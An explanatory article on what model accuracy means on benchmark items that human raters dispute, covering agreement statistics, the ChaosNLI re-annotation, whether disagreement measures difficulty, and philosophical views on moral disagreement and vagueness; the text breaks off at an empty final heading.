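# What model accuracy means on items that people dispute

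## Raters, labels and measures of agreement

Researchers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and report its accuracy, the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. A key is easy to check if the questions are about sums or capital cities, but many benchmarks ask questions whose answers are harder to check, such as whether a post is hateful, whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two chatbot replies is better. The key to these benchmarks comes from people, who disagree on some of the questions. The meaning of a model's accuracy on those questions depends on how the key was made and how much the people disagreed.

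An *item* is one question, text or pair of responses to label. *Raters* (many papers call them "annotators" or "coders") label the items, and those who label the same items under the same instructions form a *panel*. The *majority label* is the answer that most of the panel gives. The *soft label* is the share of raters who gave each answer, such as 60% yes and 40% no. An item is *contested* if the panel splits on it, though studies differ on how large the split has to be.

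### From votes to an answer key

Natural language inference is a useful task for seeing how an answer key is made, because its best-known datasets include the individual votes. A rater reads sentences A and B and decides whether A implies B ("entailment"), rules B out ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset for this task built from photo captions. Online workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a definitely true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false one.

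This produced about 570,000 sentence pairs, each with the label its writer had in mind. For roughly a tenth of them, four more workers each chose a label, which made five votes per pair, and any label with at least three votes went into the key. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and testing. All five raters agreed on 58.3%. On the remaining 40% or so, one or two of the five raters chose a different label from the one in the key. The majority label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of cases.

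Later work kept this procedure. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MNLI, a successor dataset with more varied texts. The paper used the same five-vote system and advised against testing on items without three matching votes. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which applies both datasets to large language models, also excludes these items. This removes only items with no majority. Items with a three-to-two split remain, and count as much toward accuracy as items with a unanimous vote.

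One SNLI item with such a split has a caption that describes a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and a second sentence that reads "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the original raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the key lists "entailment". When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, put the item to 100 new raters, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. A model that answers "neutral" gets no credit under the original key, although half of the larger panel gave the same answer.

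### Agreement over a dataset

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label:

Aₒ = (items with matching labels) / (all items)

Raw agreement between raters can be high simply because one label is rare. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, only about 200 of which belong to passages that rename a gene. If two raters each marked 200 words and symbols, with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98% of the text.

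Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares raw agreement with the agreement one would expect if both raters had handed out labels at random, each at their own usual rates:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₑ = Σₖ p₁(k) · p₂(k)

Here p₁(k) is the share of items to which the first rater gave label k, and p₂(k) is the same share for the second rater. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

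Suppose two raters label 100 items "yes" or "no". Both choose "no" on 90. On the other 10 they differ: the first rater alone chooses "yes" on five, and the second rater alone on the other five. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater used "no" 95 times and "yes" five times, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Kappa can be low even when two raters give the same answer on 90 of 100 items, if they never agree on a "yes". Their labels then give no evidence that they can tell the "yes" items from the rest, which is the ability kappa measures. Kappa does not measure whether the 90 shared "no" labels are right. A low kappa can seem perverse when agreement is this high, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists such results under the name "κ paradox".

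Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For plain categories and two raters, Dₒ is the share of items on which the labels differ. Dₑ is the chance that two labels differ when drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset, regardless of who gave them. The example above has 200 labels, 190 "no" and 10 "yes". Dₒ is 0.10, Dₑ is 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.0955, and alpha is about −0.047.

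James treats alpha and Cohen's kappa as mathematically equivalent for two raters with no missing labels. In the example they are close but not equal, since kappa is −0.053 before rounding. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that kappa uses each rater's own label rates, whereas alpha pools the labels and adds a correction for small samples. The two raters in this example have identical rates, so the correction accounts for the whole gap. Alpha's practical advantage is that it works for any number of raters, allows missing labels and can count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one.

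Many papers on larger panels report Fleiss's kappa, which despite its name pools the labels as alpha does and usually gives a very similar value. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.70 overall, 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. According to Artstein, computational linguists commonly accept values above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower values in some circumstances.

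Agreement shows that labels are reliable, meaning that raters apply them consistently, but consistent raters can all make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong about what happened.

### Agreement on one item

A kappa of 0.70 for a whole dataset gives no information about the parachute item in particular. Kappa and alpha need many items, because the chance term comes from how often raters use each label across the dataset. For one item with a panel of c raters, of whom nₖ chose label k, the equivalent of raw agreement is the share of rater pairs who match:

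agreement on the item = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1))

Another common measure is entropy, which captures how evenly the votes spread over the labels. With pₖ as the share of raters who chose label k,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy of the votes, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are evenly split. With three labels, the maximum is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If 62% of a panel choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction, the terms −p log₂ p are 0.43, 0.50 and 0.38, and they sum to an entropy of about 1.31 bits.

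| Votes of 100 raters | Majority share | Matching pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 (the parachute item) | 50% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 62 / 25 / 13 | 62% | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 34% | 0.33 | 1.58 |

In the middle rows, the 62/25/13 item looks less contested than the parachute item by majority share but is more contested by entropy, because some raters also chose the third label. A study that sorts items by majority share can therefore identify different items as contested than one that sorts them by entropy.

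A single agreement figure for a dataset can also conceal groups of items on which raters hardly agree. Artstein reports a study in which four raters scored the coherence of a talking computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 for all replies together and 0.794 for replies that addressed the user's question. For the evasive replies that the character gave when it had not understood, which made up about half the data, alpha was 0.097, close to chance. The overall figure stayed high because the raters could tell the two groups of replies apart, even though they hardly agreed on how to score replies within the evasive group.

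### The panel and the instructions

How raters split on an item depends partly on the item, but a different panel can produce a different split. In another study that Artstein describes, five people judged the output of a program that generates sentences, and alpha for pairs of them ranged from 0.593 to 0.801. One rater was something of an outlier, but even without that person the pairs differed by about 0.1. Raters' backgrounds can also shift their answers in a consistent direction. Raters with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" in patient records to express a higher likelihood than lay raters did. A panel made up only of doctors might therefore agree closely on an item that would divide a panel of doctors and lay people.

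Instructions can matter even more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and reached 73.9% raw agreement and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 93.7% and 0.78. The third group answered the second group's question with only a short definition, and agreed no better than the first (72.5% and 0.15).

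So agreement rose because of the detailed guidelines rather than the wording of the question. The guided raters were applying a rule that someone else had written. Their high agreement shows that the rule was clear enough to apply, not that they had come to share a view of what is hateful.

Sometimes a label is unclear only because an instruction is missing. Bowman and colleagues discuss the pair "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic". If both sentences describe the same event, they contradict each other. If they may describe different events, the label is neutral. A rule that any two sentences always describe the same event would settle the matter, but it would also make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues instead tied both sentences to one photo, which reduced the problem but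 did not remove it.

### From noise to human label variation

For a long time, researchers usually tried to eliminate disagreement among raters. They wrote guidelines, measured agreement, revised the guidelines until the agreement coefficient was high enough, and settled the remaining disagreements by vote or discussion. This approach treats a dissenting label as noise around a *ground truth*, an answer that is correct by some standard other than the votes. It works well for questions such as whether an image contains a bird.

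In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argued against assuming a single ground truth. They wrote that more than one answer is often correct, and that even when only one is, disagreement among raters makes it hard to establish which. They traced disagreement to the rater, the item and the circumstances of the labelling, and found it even in apparently objective tasks such as tagging parts of speech. Other researchers had proposed testing only on items with high agreement, but Basile and colleagues objected that this may raise scores but misrepresents the task.

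Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon its current name. The term *human label variation* covers plausible differences in the labels people give, whether they come from ambiguity, subjective judgement or the existence of several acceptable answers. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid. Slips of attention count as errors rather than variation. This distinction is hard to apply because a careless vote for "neutral" and a considered one look identical in the data, and Plank lists telling them apart among the open problems. Both papers argue a position without showing how much of the disagreement in a given dataset is legitimate.

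That uncertainty carries over to the models. Nie and colleagues found that language models did far worse on the items that divided their raters than on the items where nearly everyone agreed, and a low score of this kind has three possible readings:

- **Weak skill.** The item has a correct answer, the key contains it, and the model failed to find it.
- **An unreliable key.** The item has a correct answer, but the votes produced a different one, through carelessness, a small panel or poor instructions. A model can then lose credit for being right.
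- **No single correct answer.** More than one label is defensible, or none is, and the key holds whichever happened to win the vote.

A model that answers "neutral" on the parachute item loses the same credit under all three.

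## Human disagreement as a measure of difficulty

To see where a model loses points, researchers often group test items by how much raters agreed on them and compute the model's accuracy for each group. Accuracy usually falls as agreement falls. Many researchers then call the low-agreement items difficult and treat the drop in accuracy as a sign that models lack the skill to answer them.

The *difficulty* of an item is how likely a respondent of a given skill is to miss its correct answer, so an item without a correct answer has no difficulty to measure. Agreement is calculated from the votes alone and doesn't require a correct answer. Using agreement to measure difficulty therefore assumes a link between the two, and the best-known evidence for that link comes from the ChaosNLI dataset.

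### ChaosNLI

Nie and colleagues, whose 100 raters split evenly on the parachute item, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items. Of these, 1,514 come from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. The researchers picked SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five raters had chosen the key's label, so these items are not typical of the two datasets. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, a dataset for "abductive" inference, and were not selected for disagreement. For each αNLI item, a rater reads the beginning and end of a very short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for how one led to the other.

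Researchers usually spot careless raters by their disagreement with everyone else, but Nie and colleagues were studying disagreement itself, so they tested their raters on separate items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. A rater had to get five of these right before starting, and about 40% of the applicants for SNLI and MNLI failed. After a training phase, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check of the same kind. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks dropped below 75% or who missed four in a row. Accuracy on the checks settled at around 92%, so carelessness probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

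The larger panels' majority label differed from the old key on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. The old αNLI key rested on a single label per item. Some items that looked contested with five raters were hardly contested with 100. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five raters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. An MNLI item about a man cocking a pair of pistols went from a three-to-two majority for neutral to 94 votes for entailment.

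Any study that sorts items by agreement risks misplacing some of them in this way, because most datasets have only three to five labels per item, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). With five votes, the items that have a majority fall into three groups: those with three, four or five matching votes. The three-vote group mixes items that people really dispute with items like the headphones one, on which nearly everyone in a larger panel would agree.

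Nie and colleagues then tested nine language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which were leading models at the time. For SNLI and MNLI, the models had trained on more than 900,000 labelled sentence pairs. The researchers computed the entropy of the 100 votes on each item, divided the items by entropy into groups of about equal size, and measured how often each model gave the majority label. Accuracy was about 0.9 in the group with the most agreement and about 0.5 in the group with the least. Most models scored below 0.60 in the latter group, and some did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common label.

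Nie and colleagues concluded from this that models had almost solved the high-agreement items. They called agreement an intrinsic property of an item and suggested that it can indicate how difficult the item is to model. They also doubted whether it was useful to keep comparing models on low-agreement items, where a model can do little more than guess which opinion prevailed. These conclusions are in tension, because a benchmark needs difficult items to tell strong models from weak ones, but guessing which opinion narrowly prevailed tests very little.

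Part of the fall may also reflect a difference between two kinds of text, because Nie and colleagues pooled SNLI and MNLI before dividing the items. MNLI's texts are more varied and complex than SNLI's photo captions, and they may be overrepresented among the disputed items. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training models with ambiguous labels, sorts ChaosNLI items by fixed entropy cut-offs, and 921 of the 1,243 items in its high-entropy group come from MNLI.

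### Newer models on the same items

If contested items were simply difficult, much stronger models should do much better on them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. About equal numbers of items had low, middle and high entropy. The models matched the majority of the 100 votes on 84% to 94% of the αNLI items and 71% to 85% of the SNLI items, but on only 60% to 72% of the MNLI items. The 32 models averaged 66% on MNLI, compared with 64% for the best model in the 2020 study.

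This comparison puts the newer models at a disadvantage. The 2020 models had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples with the same kind of label, while Li and colleagues' prompt asked the newer models for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" without defining these terms. The human raters had definitions, such as "definitely correct" for entailment. A model that interprets "entailment" more strictly or loosely than the raters did will lose points for reasons that have little to do with its skill at inference.

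Other results also count against the idea that low scores reflect a lack of one general skill. Grok 4.6 came last of the 32 models on MNLI and first on αNLI. All 32 models missed the same 38 MNLI items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. These shared errors could occur because the items are very hard, the answer keys are wrong, or the models read the items in the same way. Li and colleagues note that the clustering does not show its cause.

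Changing the order of the three label names in the prompt sometimes changed a model's answer. In 701 cases, a model switched away from the majority label on an MNLI item, and in 90% of these it switched to the label that was second most popular among the human raters. Models thus tend to move between the same labels that divide people. One would expect this if both labels were defensible, but a tempting wrong answer could also attract both people and models.

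Extra reasoning provides another test of the difficulty reading, because it should help when an answer exists but is hard to find. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of seven open models before and after the models wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of all seven on SNLI and αNLI, but lowered the accuracy of five on MNLI, in one case from 0.705 to 0.614. The difficulty reading therefore fits SNLI and αNLI better than it fits MNLI. Long reasoning may lead a model to interpret MNLI items more strictly than the raters did, who spent a median of 13 seconds on each, but this is a conjecture.

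### From disagreement to difficulty

Accuracy does fall with agreement, in ChaosNLI and elsewhere. To conclude that the fall measures difficulty, one also has to assume that

1. each contested item has a correct answer, and the key contains it;
2. raters split because that answer is hard to find;
3. items that are hard for people are hard for models;
4. the model's score would not fall on contested items for some other reason.

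*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) draws this conclusion explicitly. Its dataset, UPHELD, consists of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. At each turn, a language model wrote an alternative next line, and five raters judged it, for example by scoring from 1 to 5 how closely its content matched the scriptwriter's line. Language models prompted to act as raters, called AI judges, then scored the same lines, and the paper measures how well each judge agreed with the score most raters had given.

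| Raters who gave the winning score | Human figure | AI judge (scale of 1 to 5) | AI judge (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Both judges did worse as the raters' agreement fell, and Subasic and colleagues concluded that human disagreement is "a valid measure of data difficulty". But the human figure has to fall too, because it appears to be the share of raters who gave the most common score. That share is 1.00 if all five agree and cannot be high if only two do. Any respondent who answers roughly as the raters do will show the same fall. Relative to the human figure, the judge on the five-point scale did best on the most contested items, reaching 72% of that figure in the group with the least agreement, 55% in the middle group and 63% in the group with full agreement.

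UPHELD better supports the weaker claim that full agreement is some evidence that an item is easy. Its raters agreed most on two kinds of control item, lines picked at random and rephrasings of the scriptwriter's own line. Hardly anyone could misjudge how closely these match the original. But a split item is not necessarily difficult, because raters can also split when the scale allows more than one reasonable score.

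The way researchers compute a score can also lower it on contested items. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) trained three small language models on SNLI and followed 3,647 items during training. They recorded how often a model got each item right, the probability it gave the correct label (its confidence), and its loss, which rises as that probability falls. All three measures correlated with the entropy of the raters' votes.

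The "correct label" in these measures is the one in the answer key, so their link with entropy is partly built in. Suppose a model predicts the raters so well that its probabilities equal the soft label. On a unanimous item, its confidence in the key's label is 1 and its loss is 0. On an item with a 60/40 split, its confidence is 0.6 and its loss is −log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.74 bits. The split item is harder by these measures, even though the model has nothing left to learn about how people answer it. Toborek and colleagues attribute the link to a "shared dependence on label uncertainty".

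Their study also measured properties of the text, such as sentence length, rare words, grammatical complexity and readability. Together, these explained less than 5% of the variation in the raters' entropy and less than 10% of the variation in any training measure. This suggests that hard-to-read sentences were not the main reason raters disagreed on SNLI items.

Another possible cause of disagreement is an unclear question. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) tests whether models can check the abstracts of clinical trials against a standard list of reporting criteria. For each of 139 abstracts, a model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the title identifies the study as randomised. The researchers ranked the criteria by difficulty using the kappa that expert raters in an earlier study had reached on each one,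 which ranged from 0.38 for describing the trial's design to 1.00 for giving a registration number. They state their assumption that more disagreement means a criterion is imprecisely described and therefore harder to evaluate.

Across criteria, the models' accuracy correlated with kappa, but the correlation weakened as the prompt included more worked examples with explanations, and these longer prompts also gave the best accuracy. Laï-king and Paroubek infer that the examples help models understand the task and handle the difficult criteria better. But if a few examples remove much of the problem, the abstracts themselves were probably not that hard to judge. The models had lacked a clear account of what the criterion meant, as the hate-speech raters had before they received detailed guidelines. When the researchers checked 100 of the best model's wrong answers by hand, they traced most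 to a misunderstanding of the question, and they note that some definitions may be imprecise even for a human evaluator.

Kappa is also an awkward measure of difficulty because it depends on how often raters use each label. The criterion on how researchers assigned patients to groups had the second-lowest kappa, 0.49, yet the best model was very accurate on it, probably because almost all the abstracts had the same answer. Such an imbalance tends to lower kappa and raise accuracy, regardless of how hard the abstracts are to read.

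Items that people find hard may not be hard for models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 153 people with 20 models on 960 questions about images. The questions and their answer keys came from ten existing benchmarks, so the participants' votes did not affect which answer counted as correct. Difficulty can therefore be measured directly as the share of people who get a question wrong.

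Kang and colleagues showed participants images either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and gave them the question either before or after the image. Participants answered 66.9% of questions correctly in the worst condition and 81.0% in the best, and the share of items with unanimous answers rose from 21.6% to 44.8%. Disagreement increased with difficulty, which supports the idea that hard items can divide people. But the items were the same in every condition, so agreement cannot depend on the item alone.

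People can also agree on a wrong answer. On one item with two options, all five participants who read the question first and had unlimited time answered correctly. When others saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, five of six chose the wrong option. Sorting by agreement would have placed this item among the easier ones.

The models' mistakes followed a different pattern from people's. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 items that most people missed even in the best condition. For the eleven strongest models of the main type, 76% of these items came from three benchmarks that made up only 30% of the test. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Of the 518 items that people answered correctly in the best condition, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven models. People can therefore disagree on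 an item because of the limits of a screen or of human eyesight, and researchers can learn little from such an item about what a model can do.

### What a fresh panel shows

Some contested items are surely difficult, but accuracy would fall as agreement falls under any of the three explanations for a low score. If models lack skill, they will miss the items that people also struggle with. If the key is unreliable, it is least reliable where the vote was close, so even a perfect respondent loses points there. If an item has no single correct answer, a defensible answer will often fail to match the key.

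Scoring a new group of people on the same items can narrow this down. Nie and colleagues randomly sampled 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI and collected another 100 votes per item from new raters. They then scored these raters' majority label as if it were a model's answer, once against the old key and once against the key from the first 100 votes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items whose majority label changed | 32% | 25% | 11% |
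| RoBERTa-large, old key | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa-large, new key | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fresh crowd, old key | 0.66 | 0.775 | 0.885 |
| Fresh crowd, new key | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 32 newer models, new key (Li and colleagues) | 0.60–0.72 | 0.71–0.85 | 0.84–0.94 |

Against the old MNLI key, the best model scored 0.67 and the crowd scored 0.66, but the key limited both scores. The majority label changed on 32% of the items, so a respondent who always gave the new majority label would have scored only 0.68 against the old key. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the model was as good as the combined opinion of 100 people.

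With the new key, the crowd's score rose to 0.86 and the model's fell to 0.64. The poor key had therefore lowered the crowd's score by 20 points and hidden a 22-point gap between the crowd and the model. The crowd's score is based on only 200 items, so its margin of error is about five points either way, but the gap is much larger than that. The best of the 32 newer models is still 14 points behind the crowd on MNLI, though only about 3 or 4 points behind on αNLI.

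A model's score changes between the two keys only because of the items whose majority label changed. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large matched the old label on about 62 more of these items than it matched the new one. It may have learned the original raters' habits, since its training labels came from the same source. On SNLI, it matched the new label on about 57 more of these items than the old one. Its answers on these SNLI items had often been scored as wrong under the five-vote key, although most people turned out to prefer them.

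The fresh crowd separates an unreliable key from the other two explanations. Models scored low on contested items partly because the key was based on too few votes, but they still fell short with a better key. Both scores measure how well the models predict the answer most people would give, so a low score would show a lack of skill at inference only if the majority is right. A second panel that reproduces a 70/30 split shows that the split is stable, but the 30% may be making a common mistake or reading the sentence in an equally valid way.

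On some items the votes are tied or nearly tied. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) counts 28 ChaosNLI items that end in an exact tie even with 100 votes. In one αNLI story, Uncle Jock cannot believe that he is rich, lives well for a year and is then poor again. Of the 100 raters, 48 thought the better explanation was that he spent his money on extravagant things, and 52 that he managed his finances poorly. The old answer key listed the extravagant spending, and the new one lists the poor management. A model that chooses the spending has failed to predict the majority in a 52 to 48 vote. Whether it has also made a mistake depends on whether the story has one best explanation, and more votes would not settle that.

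## What could make an answer to a disputed question correct

The explanation of Uncle Jock's poverty that won 52 votes is correct only if something makes it better than the one that won 48. There are four possible cases:

1. A fact independent of the raters makes one answer correct. Rome is the capital of Italy however a panel votes.
2. A rule makes one answer correct. If a forum bans posts that mock a person's intelligence, a post that does so breaks the ban.
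3. The response of a named population makes one answer correct. If the question is what most readers would infer from a sentence, the correct answer is whatever most readers do infer.
4. No standard selects one answer. Several answers are defensible, or none is, and the item is *indeterminate*.

If the correct answer is whatever most readers infer, votes from a large, representative sample of readers come close to settling it, because the votes record what readers infer. If a fact or a rule determines the answer, votes are only evidence, and the majority can be wrong. If the item is indeterminate, the majority label shows only which answer was more popular.

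It is often unclear which case an item belongs to. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The table lists this puzzle with the parachute item, the reply "Nice one, genius" under a post that contains a mistake, and a hospital's choice of which of two patients gets its last ventilator.

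| Item | Independent fact | Rule | Named population | No single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Hall | Switching wins two times in three | The show's rules limit what the host may do | Most people say that switching makes no difference | If the puzzle leaves the host's behaviour open |
| Parachute item | Whether the person really was falling to safety | The guideline's definition of "entailment" | What most readers would infer from the caption | If the definition allows two readings |
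| "Nice one, genius" | Whether the writer meant to offend | The forum's policy on mockery | Whether most of the forum's users find it insulting | If it is a borderline insult |
| Last ventilator | An objective moral truth, if there is one | The hospital's written protocol | What most people in a country think right | If nothing ranks the values at stake |

The Monty Hall problem has no single correct answer unless it says how the host chooses which door to open. The contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats, and may switch after the host opens another door and reveals a goat. If the host must always reveal a goat, switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first pick was a goat. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random, the first pick is the car in a third of games, the host exposes the car by accident in another third, and the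 car is behind the remaining door in the last third. Switching then wins only half of the games in which a goat appears.

The rule matters even more for the parachute item. The guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) define entailment as a second sentence that is "definitely true" given the first. Someone gliding under a parachute may still crash, so "neutral" is the better label under this rule. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) also counts what a reader can reasonably infer using shared background knowledge. Most people with an open parachute land safely, so there is a good case for "entailment" under this looser rule. Raters can apply it consistently, too. At least two of three expert raters agreed with the given label on 93.5% of the items checked in the paper.

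Raters on the same panel may apply different rules. In an item from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the first sentence places some original wax models in a museum and the second reads "Thousands of people come to see the wax models." The original MNLI raters had all chosen neutral. Of the new raters, 73% chose neutral, 23% entailment and 4% contradiction. One explanation for "neutral" was that the text does not mention visitor numbers. One for "entailment" was that museums usually draw many people, so thousands of visitors are likely. Both points are true, but the explanations differ on whether a statement that is only likely counts as entailed.

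Plank contrasts asking what the capital of Italy is, where it makes sense to assume a ground truth, with asking whether a comment is toxic, where it often does not. For example, the writer of "Nice one, genius" may have meant it as a friendly joke, but the forum's policy may still forbid it, and the forum's users may disagree about it. An answer key containing only "insult: yes" does not specify whether a model should judge the writer's intent, the forum's policy or the users' opinions.

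### From disagreement to no correct answer

Philosophers have long debated whether lasting disagreement shows that a question has no correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), much of the modern debate goes back to John Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no moral facts. Mackie accepted that scientists also disagree, but he put this down to inadequate evidence. He thought moral codes vary because ways of life vary. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

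The encyclopedia entry identifies a gap in this argument. Mackie's explanation of moral variety could be right whether or not moral facts exist, so it shows at most that the variety gives no support to belief in them. To conclude that there is no truth, one needs a further premise that connects truth with agreement. The philosopher David Wiggins formulated one: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Applied to a test item, a simple version of the argument runs:

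1. Attentive, informed people keep disagreeing about the item.
2. If the item had a correct answer, such people would converge on it.
3. So the item has no correct answer.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the Monty Hall problem casts doubt on the second. In 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant correctly explained in *Parade* magazine that switching doors is the better choice, and thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her that she was wrong.

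Mathematics also has questions on which informed people could not reach an answer for generations. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that nobody could write a fifth power as the sum of only four positive fifth powers. For almost 200 years mathematicians could neither prove nor refute this. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

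The conjecture had been false all along, including in the years when the best-informed people had no way to settle it.

Wiggins's wording allows for such cases, since it predicts convergence only under favourable circumstances, and mathematicians did converge once they had the equation. But the first premise then has to change too, from ordinary disagreement to disagreement that would survive in the best conditions people could hope for, which the encyclopedia entry calls "radical". Many moral disputes may not be radical in this sense. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, and self-interest, prejudice and a lack of systematic reflection can also prolong their disagreement. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for too short a time to give up hope of agreement.

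It is hard to show that any real disagreement is radical. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich proposed a candidate from psychological research on white Americans, which found that a "culture of honor" in the South permits harsh responses to minor insults. They argued that ignorance of facts could not reasonably explain this difference between South and North. But they called their conclusion tentative because more reflection on both sides might remove the difference.

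If "informed people" means people as they are, the argument's second premise is false, and if it means people in ideal conditions, hardly anyone can check the first premise. Raters who label an inference item within seconds are not in ideal conditions, so their disagreement cannot show that the item has no correct answer.

### Vague words

If some truths are unknowable, people might fail to agree even in ideal conditions. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that this is true of vague words such as "bald", "child" and presumably "insult".

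His view is a response to an ancient puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates with the word "child". A one-day-old human being is a child. If someone is a child on one day, it seems they are still a child the next day. Repeating this step 36,499 times implies that a person of almost 100 is a child. The step must therefore fail somewhere, and in standard logic this means there is a last day of childhood. Williamson accepts that there is such a day and that nobody can know which one it is.

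Williamson explains this ignorance by how words get their meaning. He writes in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* that the actual meaning of a vague word differs from some possible alternatives in ways that its speakers cannot detect. If people used "bald" very slightly differently, its standard would be slightly stricter, and a man who now barely counts as bald would not. Someone who calls this man bald is right only by luck, since they would have said the same under the stricter standard. On this view, "Nice one, genius" either is an insult or is not, and people could not find out which, however much information they had.

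Many philosophers find it incredible that such loose usage could fix an exact boundary. Hartry Field objected that if old age had a threshold, it would make sense to fear having just passed it, yet no rational person can have this fear. A rival view, supervaluationism, is that borderline statements are neither true nor false. If a reply is a borderline insult, "This reply is an insult" has no truth-value and the item is indeterminate, but "This reply is an insult or it is not" is still true, because it is true wherever one reasonably draws the line.

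The choice between these views makes little difference to an answer key. If Williamson is right, one label is correct but nobody can know which. If the supervaluationists are right, neither is. In both cases, researchers have no evidence that would justify crediting one label over the other. They can write a guideline that sets a boundary, but this replaces the ordinary question with a new one. *Vagueness* makes a similar point about the riddle of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. A speaker who declares that "decapitate" means "remove a head" is answering a different question.

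Some questions look vague but have definite answers. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. Vagueness also explains some disputes poorly. According to the encyclopedia entry on moral disagreement, competent people who recognise a borderline case should hold back from a firm opinion. Yet the fiercest moral disputes are between people who have thought hard and are confident. Raters often have to choose a label whether or not they have an opinion, so a 50/50 split could come from two confident camps or from 100 people who would rather have abstained.

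### Disagreement without fault

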